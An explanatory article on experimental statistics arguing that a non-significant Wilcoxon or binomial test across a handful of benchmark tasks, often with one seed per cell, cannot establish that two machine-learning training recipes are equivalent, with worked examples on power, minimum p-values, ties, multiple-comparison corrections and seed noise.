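# Why a non-significant paired test across a few tasks does not show that two training recipes are equivalent

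## The experiment and the inference drawn from it

A training recipe is the complete procedure for producing a machine-learning model, including the data, objective, optimiser and all settings. Researchers often compare recipes hoping to find no difference, because a recipe that needs half the memory or skips a resource-intensive stage is worth adopting if its models are as good as before. The evidence for this is usually a statistical test that found no significant difference. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe "on par" as a recurring conclusion in the field that often rests on two or three training runs per method. But failing to find a difference is a much weaker result than finding equality, and it is what a small experiment will usually produce.

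In a typical experiment, researchers pick a handful of benchmark tasks and, for each task, train one model with recipe A and one with recipe B. Each execution of a recipe is a run, and its seed is a number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The results go into a table with one cell for each combination of recipe and task, and each cell holds the score of a single run. The researchers then subtract A's score from B's on each task, which gives one paired difference per task, in percentage points. Pairing is sensible because tasks tend to differ from one another far more than recipes do. If both recipes score around 90 on an easy task and around 45 on a hard one, the subtraction removes that difference between the tasks.

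Here is an invented case with eight tasks:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A (points) | +2.1 | −0.6 | +1.4 | +3.0 | −1.1 | +0.4 | +1.8 | −2.0 |

Recipe B is ahead on five tasks and behind on three, with an average lead of 0.625 points. The researcher applies two common paired tests. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of B's gains with those of its losses. The binomial test, or sign test, counts only how many tasks B won. Neither result is close to significant, so the researcher concludes that the two recipes perform equally well.

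### What "non-significant" means

Both tests assume, for the sake of calculation, that the true difference between the recipes is zero, so that any one task favours A or B only by chance. This assumption is called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as lopsided as the observed data if the null hypothesis were true. Researchers choose a threshold in advance, called the significance level, which is nearly always 0.05. If the p-value falls below it, they reject the null hypothesis and call the difference significant. A non-significant result means only that they did not reject the null hypothesis.

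The procedure can go wrong in two ways. A false positive occurs when it rejects although there is no true difference, and the significance level caps the rate of these errors at 5%. A false negative occurs when it fails to reject although there is a true difference. The procedure does not cap the rate of false negatives, which depends on how large the true difference is, how many pairs the researchers collected and how noisy the scores are.

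Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a stated true difference exists, so the false-negative rate for these tests is one minus the power. Power depends on the size of that difference, and the same test can have excellent power against a ten-point gap and almost none against a one-point gap. *Merged amplitude encoding for Chebyshev quantum Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026), a study of two ways to load data into a small quantum model, reports that its Wilcoxon test on 16 pairs had about 80% power against a large effect and about 45% against a medium one. Noise in training also lowers power. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, retrained a Greek-language reasoning model and changed only the seed, its score moved by 7.7 points.

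People regularly misread a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) compared two standard classifiers on 54 datasets. On one of them, audiology, the p-value was 0.622, which does not mean there was a 62.2% chance that the classifiers perform the same. On another dataset the p-value was almost identical, at 0.598, but the differences were spread much more widely, so the case for equality was weaker. A p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the amount of data, and nobody can separate the two using the p-value alone.

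### Where the argument breaks

Written out in full, the researcher's reasoning is:

1. The null hypothesis was that the true difference between the recipes is zero.
2. The test did not reject the null hypothesis.
3. Therefore the true difference is zero, or at least negligible.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. The researcher also needs the premise that the test would very probably have rejected the null hypothesis if the recipes differed by enough to matter. This is a claim about the test's power, and nobody has checked it.

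The eight differences show why the missing premise matters. We can test the null hypothesis that B is truly better by 1.25 points by subtracting 1.25 from every difference and rerunning the tests. The Wilcoxon test does not reject this hypothesis either, and the ranks are almost exactly as lopsided as they were for zero, but in the other direction. By the binomial test, the data fit this hypothesis better than they fit zero, because four differences are above 1.25 points and four are below. If non-rejection proved that the true difference is zero, it would also prove that the true difference is 1.25 points, which is a contradiction.

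The conclusion also combines two claims, "zero" and "negligible". As the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* points out, no finite sample can show that an effect is exactly zero, because a measured difference varies randomly around its true value even when that value is zero. In 1954, Hodges and Lehmann proposed testing instead whether the means differ by no more than the smallest difference of practical interest. This test requires specifying that smallest difference, which the researcher with the eight tasks never did.

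If a test has 99% power against a two-point gap and does not reject, that is decent evidence against a two-point gap. Benavoli and his co-authors' view that no conclusion is possible when a test does not reject therefore seems slightly too strong. In the quantum-model study, the researchers compared the two encodings in ten configurations under ideal conditions, and one comparison came out significant. With 45% power, a medium effect present in every configuration should have produced four or five significant results. Finding only one is therefore evidence against a medium effect in every configuration, but it is very little evidence against a small one. The researchers themselves concluded that they could not rule out a moderate effect, and they stated that a non-significant Wilcoxon test does not prove equivalence.

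*LoRA-Diffusion* (2026), a paper on more efficient ways to fine-tune text-generating diffusion models, trained each method with five seeds on a sentiment task. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, averaged 84.81%. LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the weights, averaged 85.23%. The paper's table marks the gap "not significant", and its text takes overlapping confidence intervals to "indicate comparable performance". (A confidence interval is the range of true values that the data do not rule out at a stated confidence.) Based on the published means and standard deviations, LoRA's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 points worse to 0.9 points better than full fine-tuning's. That may well be comparable for most purposes, but it depends on whether 0.9 points is a lot, which overlapping intervals can't show.

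Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same omission in an audit of published claims that a compressed model, one stored at lower numerical precision to save memory, is equivalent to its original. None of the 16 eligible claims, drawn from method papers, model cards and vendor documentation, came with a numerical tolerance declared in advance. Singh does not call any of the claims false, and they may all be true, but without a tolerance readers have no standard to check them against.

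### Three verdicts

Much of the confusion comes from treating a test as if it had two outcomes, "different" and "the same". A comparison of two recipes has three possible verdicts:

- **Difference shown.** The data rule out a true difference of zero.
- **Parity shown.** The data rule out, at a stated error rate, every true difference larger than a margin fixed beforehand. The margin is the largest difference that would not matter for the decision at hand, written as plus or minus delta.
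- **Undecided.** The data do neither.

A non-significant paired test shows only that no difference was detected. The recipes may be equivalent, or the data may be too imprecise to tell. With an equivalence margin of plus or minus one point, the hypothetical experiment is undecided, because its data fit both a true difference of 0, which is inside the margin, and one of +1.25 points, which is outside it.

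*A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) compares two schedules for training a language model across separate data holders, with three seeds each. On the larger of its two models, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in loss ran from −0.0114 to +0.0114. On the smaller model, the same two schedules had differed by 0.0043, which lies inside that interval. The paper therefore calls the larger model's result "undecided", since the test could not distinguish equivalence from a gap of that size.

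The first two verdicts can also hold at once. On a hepatitis dataset, Benavoli and his co-authors got a p-value of 0.077 from 15 paired differences and 0.048 from all 100. The extra data made the difference significant, yet practically all of the differences were smaller than one percentage point. With a one-point margin, the two classifiers are therefore statistically different but practically equivalent. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot-control policies, avoids this overlap with a stricter rule. It declares two methods equivalent if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin, different if the whole interval lies outside it, and undecided otherwise. Under either convention, a claim of parity needs positive evidence, and the standard way to provide it is a pair of one-sided tests known as TOST.

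### The warning from medicine

The same problem arises in medicine. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a note in the *British Medical Journal*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when its p-value exceeded 0.05. The word implies that the trial showed no difference between treatments, when usually the trial has only failed to find evidence of one. The note cites a survey by Freiman and colleagues of 71 trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with p-values above 0.1. Only 30% of them had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting a 50% difference in effectiveness.

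Their clearest example is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, for bleeding veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave the trial a 5% chance of reaching significance even if the difference they considered clinically worthwhile was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. If a worthwhile difference did exist, the rule of declaring equality when the test is non-significant would have given the wrong answer 95% of the time, an error rate nobody would accept for false positives.

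Altman and Bland also show that many non-significant results together do not establish that there is no effect. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase, only five were individually significant. The pooled data showed a 22% reduction in mortality, but the lack of significance in most individual trials long delayed recognition of the drug's value. The same mistake is possible when a machine-learning paper reports "no significant difference" on many benchmark suites.

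Thirty-one years later, the misreading is still common. In *Beyond “non-significant” results* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026), Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner call reading p-values of 0.05 or more as "no effect" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. A non-significant result can arise because there is no meaningful difference, or because there is one and the sample was too small or too variable to detect it reliably. They estimate that the misreading occurs in about half of research papers and conference presentations. It may be more common in economics, where, according to *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, more than 72% of abstracts in top journals that report a non-significant finding present it as no meaningful relationship.

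One reader, commenting under Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026), found all this puritanical and argued that authors should report their numbers accurately and that trained scientists can interpret them, whatever the wording. Tomek replied that many people read shallowly and that later papers repeat claims such as "there was no difference" without the data needed to check them. Tomek's argument is stronger, and it also applies to machine learning, where a line in an abstract saying that two recipes perform equally well can easily become another team's reason to switch.

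### Small studies find equality most easily

The faulty inference also makes it easier to claim equality after an experiment with less data. If the researcher had tested forty tasks instead of eight, and each of the eight differences had occurred five times, recipe B's average lead would still be 0.625 points. But the Wilcoxon test would reject the null hypothesis, with a p-value of about 0.03. The researcher could then no longer claim equality, although only the amount of data had changed.

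This rule therefore gives anyone who wants to report that a cheaper recipe matches an expensive one an incentive to run few tasks, use one seed and accept noisy scores. This can happen without dishonesty, because compute is expensive and a small experiment is the natural one to run. Such an experiment is likely to give the desired non-significant result even if the recipes differ.

Requiring positive evidence for parity reverses the incentive, because a small or noisy study then usually comes back undecided. The University of Oxford, in its statement on the paper by Tomek and colleagues, calls this result "the honest answer". Knopov and Shvai's paper grew out of such a result. Knopov had trained two versions of an image classifier, two runs each, and their scores on a standard detection measure (AUROC, which runs from 0 to 1) came out within 0.006 of each other. The gap looked safely small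 because the margin was 0.01, but the equivalence test did not certify parity (p = 0.33). In a later simulation calibrated to those runs, the chance of certification with two runs per method was roughly 3%.

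## What the Wilcoxon and binomial tests can detect with few tasks

Checking whether the Wilcoxon and binomial tests have enough power to support the researcher's conclusion takes little more than counting. With eight tasks, they are unlikely to detect even fairly large differences, and with five they cannot detect any difference.

### The binomial test on the eight tasks

The binomial test uses only B's record of five wins and three losses. If the recipes are equal, each task is a fair coin toss, so the eight tasks have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sequences of wins and losses. Of these, 56 contain five wins for B, 28 contain six, 8 contain seven and 1 contains eight. The probability that B wins at least five tasks is therefore 93/256, or 0.36.

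The researcher had no reason to expect one recipe in particular to win more tasks, so the test also counts the 93 sequences in which A wins five or more. The two-sided p-value is 186/256, or 0.73. Two identical recipes would produce a split at least as uneven as five to three about 73% of the time.

### The Wilcoxon test on the same tasks

The Wilcoxon test uses some of the information about size. It sorts the differences by size, ignoring their signs, ranks them from 1 for the smallest to 8 for the largest, and gives each rank to the recipe that won that task:

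| Size of the difference (points) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Winner | B | A | A | B | B | A | B | B |

B's ranks add up to 1 + 4 + 5 + 7 + 8 = 25, and A's to 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. If the recipes were equal, each rank would be equally likely to go to A or B, and each total would average 18. Of the 256 ways to assign the eight ranks, 49 give A a total of 11 or less. Doubling that count to include the cases where B totals 11 or less gives an exact two-sided p-value of 98/256, or 0.38.

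A significant result would have required A's total to be 3 or less. Five of the 256 assignments meet this condition: A wins nothing, only the task ranked 1, 2 or 3, or both of the tasks ranked 1 and 2. These five and their mirror images have a combined probability of 10/256, or 0.039. Allowing a total of 4 raises this to 0.055, which is above the 0.05 threshold.

With eight tasks, the Wilcoxon test can reject at the 0.05 level even if recipe B narrowly loses one or two of them. The binomial test rejects only when one recipe wins all eight, because seven wins out of eight give a p-value of 0.070.

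Neither test's p-value depends on how far the largest difference exceeds the others. If B's lead on task 4 had been 30 points instead of 3, B's average lead would have risen from 0.625 points to 4 points, but both p-values would have stayed the same because the difference would still have had rank 8 and a plus sign.

### The smallest p-value either test can give

Under the null hypothesis, all 2ⁿ patterns of wins and losses across n untied tasks are equally likely. The two most extreme patterns are A winning every task and B winning every task, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value in the binomial test is 2/2ⁿ. The Wilcoxon test has the same minimum, because a recipe's rank total is zero only if it wins no tasks.

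| Untied tasks | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest two-sided p-value | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.0078 | 0.0020 |

With five tasks or fewer, neither test can give a two-sided p-value below 0.05. If B beat A on all five tasks, both tests would give 0.0625, whether B won each task by 20 points or by 0.2. A paper that compares two recipes on five tasks with a two-sided Wilcoxon test will therefore find "no significant difference" at the 0.05 level, whatever the scores are.

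Several papers from 2026 report the smallest p-value their tests could produce. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), a study of a system that helps people write prompts, reports an effect size of 9.69 standard deviations from only four pairs of measurements. With four pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125, which rules out significance "by construction rather than by outcome". The researchers relied mainly on whether all four pairs pointed the same way, and warned that the large effect size was an artefact of the tiny sample.

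*Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) uses ten seeds for some experiments and five or two for others. It reports Wilcoxon tests for the ten-seed experiments and makes no significance claims for the rest. Even with ten seeds, several p-values were 0.00195, the lowest possible, because the system beat most of the baselines on every seed. A larger advantage could not have lowered those p-values further.

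*Phase-HDC* (2026), a study of a memory-saving training method, applies the test to six data sets, where the smallest possible p-value is 0.031. It concludes that the test can establish "at most that a direction of difference never reverses". With only six data sets, one going the other way is enough to prevent significance.

When a test has too little data to reach significance whatever the outcome, its result should be labeled separately from other non-significant results. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through psychology experiments, computes the smallest p-value its binomial test could produce on each item. If even a perfect result could not reach 0.05, the item counts as untestable instead of scoring zero. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) similarly labels comparisons with too few seeds "undetermined". Papers on training recipes could easily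 do the same.

A one-sided test looks for an advantage in only one direction, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/2ⁿ, half that of a two-sided test. Five wins out of five would then give p = 0.031. The test is valid only if the researcher chose the direction before seeing the scores, and a researcher who wants to show that two recipes are equal has no direction to choose.

### Ties, approximations and corrections

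Researchers usually drop a task on which the two recipes score the same, because the difference has no sign. Dropping it raises the smallest p-value the test can reach. If the researcher had rounded the eight differences to whole points, B's lead of 0.4 on task 6 would have become a tie. The remaining seven tasks would split four to three, and the binomial p-value would be 1.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006), which made the Wilcoxon test a standard choice in machine learning, recommends splitting ties evenly between the two methods instead of dropping them, on the grounds that ties support the null hypothesis. This choice can determine whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. Suppose that recipe B wins six of eight tasks and ties the other two. Dropping the ties leaves six wins out of six, with a binomial p-value of 0.031. Splitting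 them gives seven wins out of eight, with a p-value of 0.070.

A large-sample approximation can also give a p-value below the smallest one the exact test can produce. With many tasks, the Wilcoxon rank total has a nearly normal distribution, and software often switches to that approximation when the data contain ties. For five wins out of five, Demšar's large-sample formula gives a p-value of 0.043, but the exact value is 0.0625. His table of critical values for the binomial test also lists five wins out of five and seven out of eight as significant at the 0.05 level, though the exact p-values are 0.0625 and 0.070. He says the number of data sets can be "as small as five", but that is too few for either test to reach two-sided significance at the 0.05 level.

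When researchers correct for multiple comparisons, the smallest p-value a test can reach matters even with more data. Running many tests will produce some significant results by luck, so the usual remedy is to demand smaller p-values. The common Holm method requires the smallest of m p-values to fall below 0.05/m before any test counts as significant. *GraphNetz* (2026), a toolkit for comparing neural networks that operate on graphs, notes that with five seeds its smallest corrected Wilcoxon p-value would be about 0.375.

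*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach, 2026) compared two reward functions for software agents that assign electric cars to charging stations. It tested four performance measures in each of six traffic scenarios, making 24 tests, each on seven matched pairs of runs. In one scenario, three measures looked worse under the new reward, with p-values between 0.031 and 0.047, but none of these differences stayed significant after Holm's correction.

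None of the 24 comparisons could have been significant after the correction, which required a p-value below 0.05/24, or 0.0021. The smallest p-value seven pairs can produce is 0.0156, so the result would have been the same even if the new reward had done worse on every seed in every scenario. Even a unanimous result would have needed ten pairs to pass. Moumni and colleagues correctly read their null result as insufficient evidence of an effect, and said that seven pairs limited what the test could detect. But the correction didn't separate real effects from chance ones here, since it would have removed both.

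### How often the tests catch a real difference

A test may be able to reach 0.05 without being likely to. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review with eight test cases, reports that its draft confused the two. The draft treated 0.0078, the smallest p-value the test could return, as a statement about power, while the published version calls it the test's resolution. The draft also said that five wins and no losses would be enough for significance, when it takes six.

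Suppose recipe B is better and would win on 75% of tasks like these. With six tasks, the binomial test rejects only if one recipe wins all six. B does that with probability 0.75⁶, so the test's power is about 0.18. With eight tasks, it rejects only if one recipe wins all eight, and the power falls to 0.75⁸, or about 0.10.

Adding two tasks made the test worse because the number of wins can change only in whole steps. With six tasks, a unanimous result has a probability of 3.1% under the null hypothesis, fairly close to the permitted 5%. With eight tasks, that probability is only 0.8%, but allowing one loss would raise the false-positive rate to 7%, so the test has to be far stricter than the 5% the researcher chose. *We Fixed the Scorer First* makes the same point about its own eight cases, where the test uses only about one sixth of its nominal 5%.

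With nine tasks, eight wins are enough for significance, and power rises to 0.30. It then falls to 0.24 at ten tasks and 0.20 at eleven before rising to 0.39 at twelve.

| Tasks | Wins needed for p < 0.05 | Chance of rejecting if recipes are equal | Chance of rejecting if B wins 75% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
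| 20 | 15 | 0.041 | 0.62 |

Even with 20 tasks, more than many papers use, a two-sided binomial test at the 5% level has a 38% chance of failing to detect the difference when one recipe has a 75% chance of winning each task.

The Wilcoxon test has more possible p-values than the binomial test and usually has more power, but calculating that power requires an assumption about the distribution of the differences. With six tasks, both tests reject only if all the differences have the same sign. If the differences are normally distributed and B's true average lead equals their standard deviation, B wins any one task with probability 0.84 and all six with probability 0.84⁶, or about 0.35. Both tests therefore fail to detect this effect about two times in three, even though it is large by the usual conventions.

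With eight tasks and the same effect, the Wilcoxon test has a power of about 0.61, and the binomial test has a power of 0.25. If the difference is normally distributed and gives B a 75% win rate, the powers are about 0.32 and 0.10.

The eight differences in the running example have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, part of which comes from the runs' random seeds. With that spread, a 75% win rate corresponds to an average lead of about 1.2 points. The researcher's Wilcoxon test would have missed a true lead of that size about two times in three, and a true lead of 0.9 points about four times in five. The researcher has to decide whether leads of this size matter, but many papers announce a new recipe based on a smaller lead.

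Losses reduce a small test's power the most, so assuming there won't be any makes the power look higher. *We Fixed the Scorer First* calculates that its eight cases would give 80% power if the better system had a probability of about 0.8 of winning each case, assuming that the cases it didn't win were ties. If they were losses instead, the test would need eight wins out of eight for a significant result, and the power would be 0.8⁸, or 17%. Recipes with scores measured to a tenth of a point seldom tie, so 17% is the more relevant figure here.

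### How much a non-significant result is worth

Power also determines how strongly a null result supports equality. With eight tasks, the binomial test fails to reach significance 99.2% of the time if the recipes are equal, and 90.0% of the time if B has a 75% chance of winning each task. A non-significant result is therefore about 1.1 times as likely when the recipes are equal as when B has that advantage.

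This number is a likelihood ratio, which measures how far the result should shift a reader's opinion. A reader who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now give equality a probability of about 52%. With 20 tasks, the probability of a null result is 95.9% under equality and 38.3% under the alternative, so the ratio is 2.5 and the reader's probability of equality should rise to about 71%. With five tasks, both probabilities are 100%, so the ratio is exactly 1 and a null result should not change the reader's opinion.

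A non-significant result is more likely if the recipes are equivalent than if they differ by the stated amount, and the ratio of the two probabilities is one minus the false-positive rate, divided by one minus the power. At 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. At 95% power it is 19, which most people would call strong evidence against the stated difference. With eight tasks and a normally distributed difference with a 75% win rate, the ratio is about 1.4 for the Wilcoxon test and 1.1 for the binomial test. Even with the Wilcoxon test, a reader who thought the two possibilities equally likely would raise the probability of equivalence only from 50% to 58%.

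The number of wins, like the non-significant result, doesn't show that the recipes are equal. The probability that B wins five of eight tasks is 0.219 if the recipes are equal and 0.208 if B wins 75% of the time, so the result is only 1.05 times as likely under equality. The win rate that fits the data best is 62.5%, which gives a probability of 0.282, so a modest advantage for B fits slightly better than no advantage.

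*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between a new training method and four baselines with five seeds in one noisy test environment. It used the Mann-Whitney test, the unpaired relative of the Wilcoxon test. The paper then simulated a case where the baselines' worst-case results were 1.5 times those of the new method, with the noise taken from the original runs. The test detected this difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. In real runs with fifteen seeds, the new method differed significantly from every baseline, with p-values below 0.002.

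With a power of 0.33, the original null result was only about 1.4 times as likely under equality as under a 1.5-fold difference. Reporting parity at that stage would have been wrong for all four baselines. The researchers ran the simulation after the fact and chose the ratio it assumed, so the power figures are rough, but they explain why the first test found no significant difference.

Relying on a small p-value without considering effect size or power can also mislead. In *Is p-value < 0.05 enough?*, Neumann, Plastino and colleagues (2020) compared classifiers on 50 data sets with the t-test and the Wilcoxon test, and found that the p-value alone can lead to wrong conclusions. Most comparisons of training recipes use far fewer data sets.

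### The case for the Wilcoxon test

Demšar wrote for researchers who compare two learning algorithms on a collection of data sets, and he mainly criticized the paired t-test. That test divides the average difference by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample to the next. In the running example, the average difference is 0.625 and the standard error is 0.616, which gives a p-value of 0.34, close to the Wilcoxon test's 0.38.

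His first objection to the t-test is that differences on unrelated data sets may not be comparable. A two-point gain on a task where every method scores 95 may mean something different from a two-point gain where every method scores 50, and averaging them assumes a common scale. The Wilcoxon test assumes only that a larger difference counts for more. His second objection is that with fewer than about 30 data sets, the t-test requires normally distributed differences, and samples that small are not enough to check this assumption. His third is that a single extreme data set can distort the average and inflate the standard error.

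He also compared the tests using 40 real data sets and several standard algorithms. He repeatedly drew ten of the data sets, varying how strongly the draw favoured those on which one algorithm did better. In 1,000 draws at each setting, the Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis more often than the t-test in almost all cases. The binomial test was much weaker, and he judged it "too weak to be generally useful".

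But this experiment can't show that the Wilcoxon test was right more often. With real data sets nobody knows whether the null hypothesis is true. Demšar says he could observe only how often each test rejected it, so a test that rejects too readily would also have done well.

### The case against it

Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, argues that the test rejects too readily in his field, information retrieval (the study of search engines), where researchers compare two systems on the same queries. He reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that many present the Wilcoxon test as the safe option when data are not normal. But the test assumes that the differences are symmetric around their centre, which only about half of the books mention. If the differences aren't symmetric, the test can reject even when the average difference is exactly zero.

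In an invented example, recipe B beats recipe A by one point on four of every five tasks and loses by four points on the fifth, so its average lead is zero. With 100 tasks, B's 80 small gains share ranks 1 to 80 in the Wilcoxon test and add up to 3,240, while A's 20 large wins take ranks 81 to 100 and add up to 1,810. The p-value is about 0.009. With ten tasks, the rank totals are 36 and 19, and the difference is far from significant.

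When differences are asymmetric, more data can make the Wilcoxon test more likely to reject even though the true mean is zero. Urbano measured asymmetry in 53,703 pairs of search systems from public evaluations, then simulated differences with a true mean of zero and various degrees of asymmetry. With a degree of asymmetry that roughly a quarter of the real pairs exceed, the Wilcoxon test rejected 9.2% of the time with 50 queries, 45% with 500 and always with 5,000. The t-test stayed between 5.0% and 5.4%, because the average of many differences becomes nearly normal even when the differences are not.

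Parapar and colleagues found in simulations that the Wilcoxon test keeps its false-positive rate at the intended level, and they recommend it. Urbano thinks the disagreement may come from how they simulated equal systems. They generated both systems' scores from the same model, so swapping the systems doesn't change the distribution, and the score differences are symmetric by construction. This explanation seems plausible, and if it is right, both sets of simulations are correct about the situations they simulate. Urbano's asymmetric case looks more realistic for two real recipes that perform equally well on average but have different strengths.

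But Urbano's main finding hardly applies to a handful of tasks. In his simulations with five queries, the Wilcoxon test almost never rejected because of the floor on its p-value. The t-test has no such floor, but with five queries it rejected too often under asymmetry, 7% of the time at the moderate level above and 19% at the most extreme one. So the t-test can detect differences with five tasks where the rank tests can't, but its false-positive rate depends on the shape of the distribution, which nobody can check with five numbers.

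Other recent work still favours the Wilcoxon test for small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated small-sample evaluations and found that both the Wilcoxon test and the t-test controlled false positives well. It recommends Wilcoxon for numeric scores, partly because that test is slightly more conservative in small samples. *GraphNetz* also uses Wilcoxon by default for small samples but reports the t-test alongside it.

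"Conservative" here means unlikely to declare a difference. This protects readers from a false claim when the researcher wants to show that B is better. But when the researcher wants to show that the recipes are equal and treats a non-significant result as proof, it makes that claim easier to reach. With five tasks, a two-sided Wilcoxon or binomial test can never reject at the 0.05 level, so this researcher would always conclude that the recipes are equal.

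### What each test means by "no difference"

Demšar and Urbano disagree partly about what the researcher wants to know. Urbano wants to know whether the average difference is zero. Demšar doubts that an average across unrelated data sets means anything, and would rather know whether one method tends to win, with larger wins counting for more. In the example with 80 small gains and 20 large losses, a significant Wilcoxon result is a false alarm if the question is about the average, but it correctly favors B if the question is which recipe would do better on a typical task.

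The reverse case is a bigger problem for claims of parity. Suppose that out of ten tasks, B gains 10 points on three and loses 2 points on the other seven, for an average lead of 1.6 points. The ranks of B's three gains add up to 27 and those of its seven losses add up to 28. Because these totals are nearly equal, the Wilcoxon p-value is 1. With 100 tasks in the same proportions, the p-value is still about 0.9, and it would take roughly 12,000 tasks to bring it below 0.05. With any realistic number of tasks, the test would find no significant difference between recipes whose average scores differ by 1.6 points.

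This pattern is plausible, for example if B fixes a failure on a few tasks and slightly lowers accuracy on the rest. Reporting the average next to the test would reveal it. The power figures above assume normally distributed differences or a stated win rate, and a test with high power under those assumptions can have almost none against a pattern like this one. The researcher should decide which kind of difference matters before choosing the test. Researchers who run equivalence tests on ranks face the same choice.

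### Tasks that are not a random sample

All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent draws from a larger population of tasks. A 75% win rate, for instance, refers to that whole population, including tasks the researcher hasn't run. Patients in a drug trial represent other people with the same disease, but it is unclear what population a list of popular benchmarks represents. Researchers choose benchmarks because they are available, expected by reviewers or used in earlier papers, and a spelling test and a chess data set don't obviously come from the same population.

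Demšar's experiment shows how much the selection of tasks can matter. He varied the bias in his draws to control how different two algorithms appeared, and he remarks that using this procedure in a real evaluation would be cheating. But a researcher can accidentally select tasks that make two recipes look more different or more alike than they are. They will look more alike, for example, if both already score near the maximum on the chosen tasks.

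These tests can be partly defended even when the researcher picked the tasks by hand. If two recipes behave identically on every task, luck decides which one's run comes out ahead on each task, and swapping the labels A and B changes nothing, so the sign patterns are equally likely. *Evaluating Neural Decompilation of Dart AOT Binaries* (Abualazm, Aboelhassan and Wassal, 2026), a study of models that turn compiled programs back into source code, relies on this kind of reasoning. It states the assumption explicitly and treats its results as conditional on the particular models trained.

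This defence lets a researcher reject only the null hypothesis that the recipes are identical on the chosen tasks. A claim of parity usually extends to tasks that other people will care about, which the defence does not cover. In one set of experiments, Abualazm and colleagues had five matched blocks of runs, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, and they later added a sixth for a single comparison. They treat the six-block result only as supporting evidence because they had already seen the first five, and they state that they never interpret non-significance as equivalence.

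Overlapping tasks make the problem worse. If two of the eight benchmarks contain nearly the same questions, a win on one almost guarantees a win on the other, and the researcher has closer to seven independent tasks than eight. *CogArena* shrinks the sample size before testing to account for correlation between successive trials by the same agent. If the correlation between neighbouring trials is 0.5, its formula counts 24 trials as 8. No equally simple formula exists for a suite of benchmarks, but treating related tasks as independent overstates the evidence. Eight related tasks can provide only as much evidence as five or six independent ones, and with five, neither test can reach significance.

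## What one training seed per cell hides

Each paired difference compares two trained models, but the calculations so far have treated it as a fact about the two recipes. If the researcher reran recipe B on task 4 with a new seed, the model would get a different score, and B's 3.0-point lead would change. With one run per cell, the results table doesn't show whether the lead would change by a tenth of a point or by five points.

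### Three sources of noise

Another team that repeats the eight-task experiment could get different numbers because it used different test questions. A benchmark includes only a sample of the possible questions, and for a model that gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, this sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. The team will also have trained with different seeds, and it may have picked different tasks, some of which suit recipe B better than others.

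A larger test set reduces only the noise from test questions. Reducing seed noise requires more training runs, and reducing noise from the choice of tasks requires more tasks. Papers that report only one kind of uncertainty usually report the noise from test questions, because a single trained model is enough to calculate it.

Usually, though, researchers score both recipes on the same test set and want to know which does better on that set. Knopov and Shvai show that, for this narrower question, the spread between runs already contains all the relevant noise, so adding a separate term for test questions exaggerates the uncertainty. One of their examples is MultiBERTs, a public collection of 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained from a different seed. On SST-2, a sentiment task with 872 test sentences, the textbook formula for question noise gives a variance 3.6 times as large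 as the variance observed between runs. All 25 runs got the same 82% of the sentences right, so their scores could not differ much.

Answering the narrower question doesn't rule out that one recipe happens to suit this particular sample of questions, and more runs will never reveal that. Resampling the questions can show how much this matters, but only other benchmarks can show whether the benchmark itself is unrepresentative.

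Scores also vary at test time when a language model chooses its words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested nine models 20 times each without retraining them. On two mathematics competitions with 30 and 40 questions, scores moved by 5 to 15 points between evaluations. Averaging repeated evaluations reduces this noise with little compute, and the paper recommends at least ten. But even 64 evaluations of one trained model, the number DeepSeek uses for its reasoning models, can't show how much scores vary between training runs.

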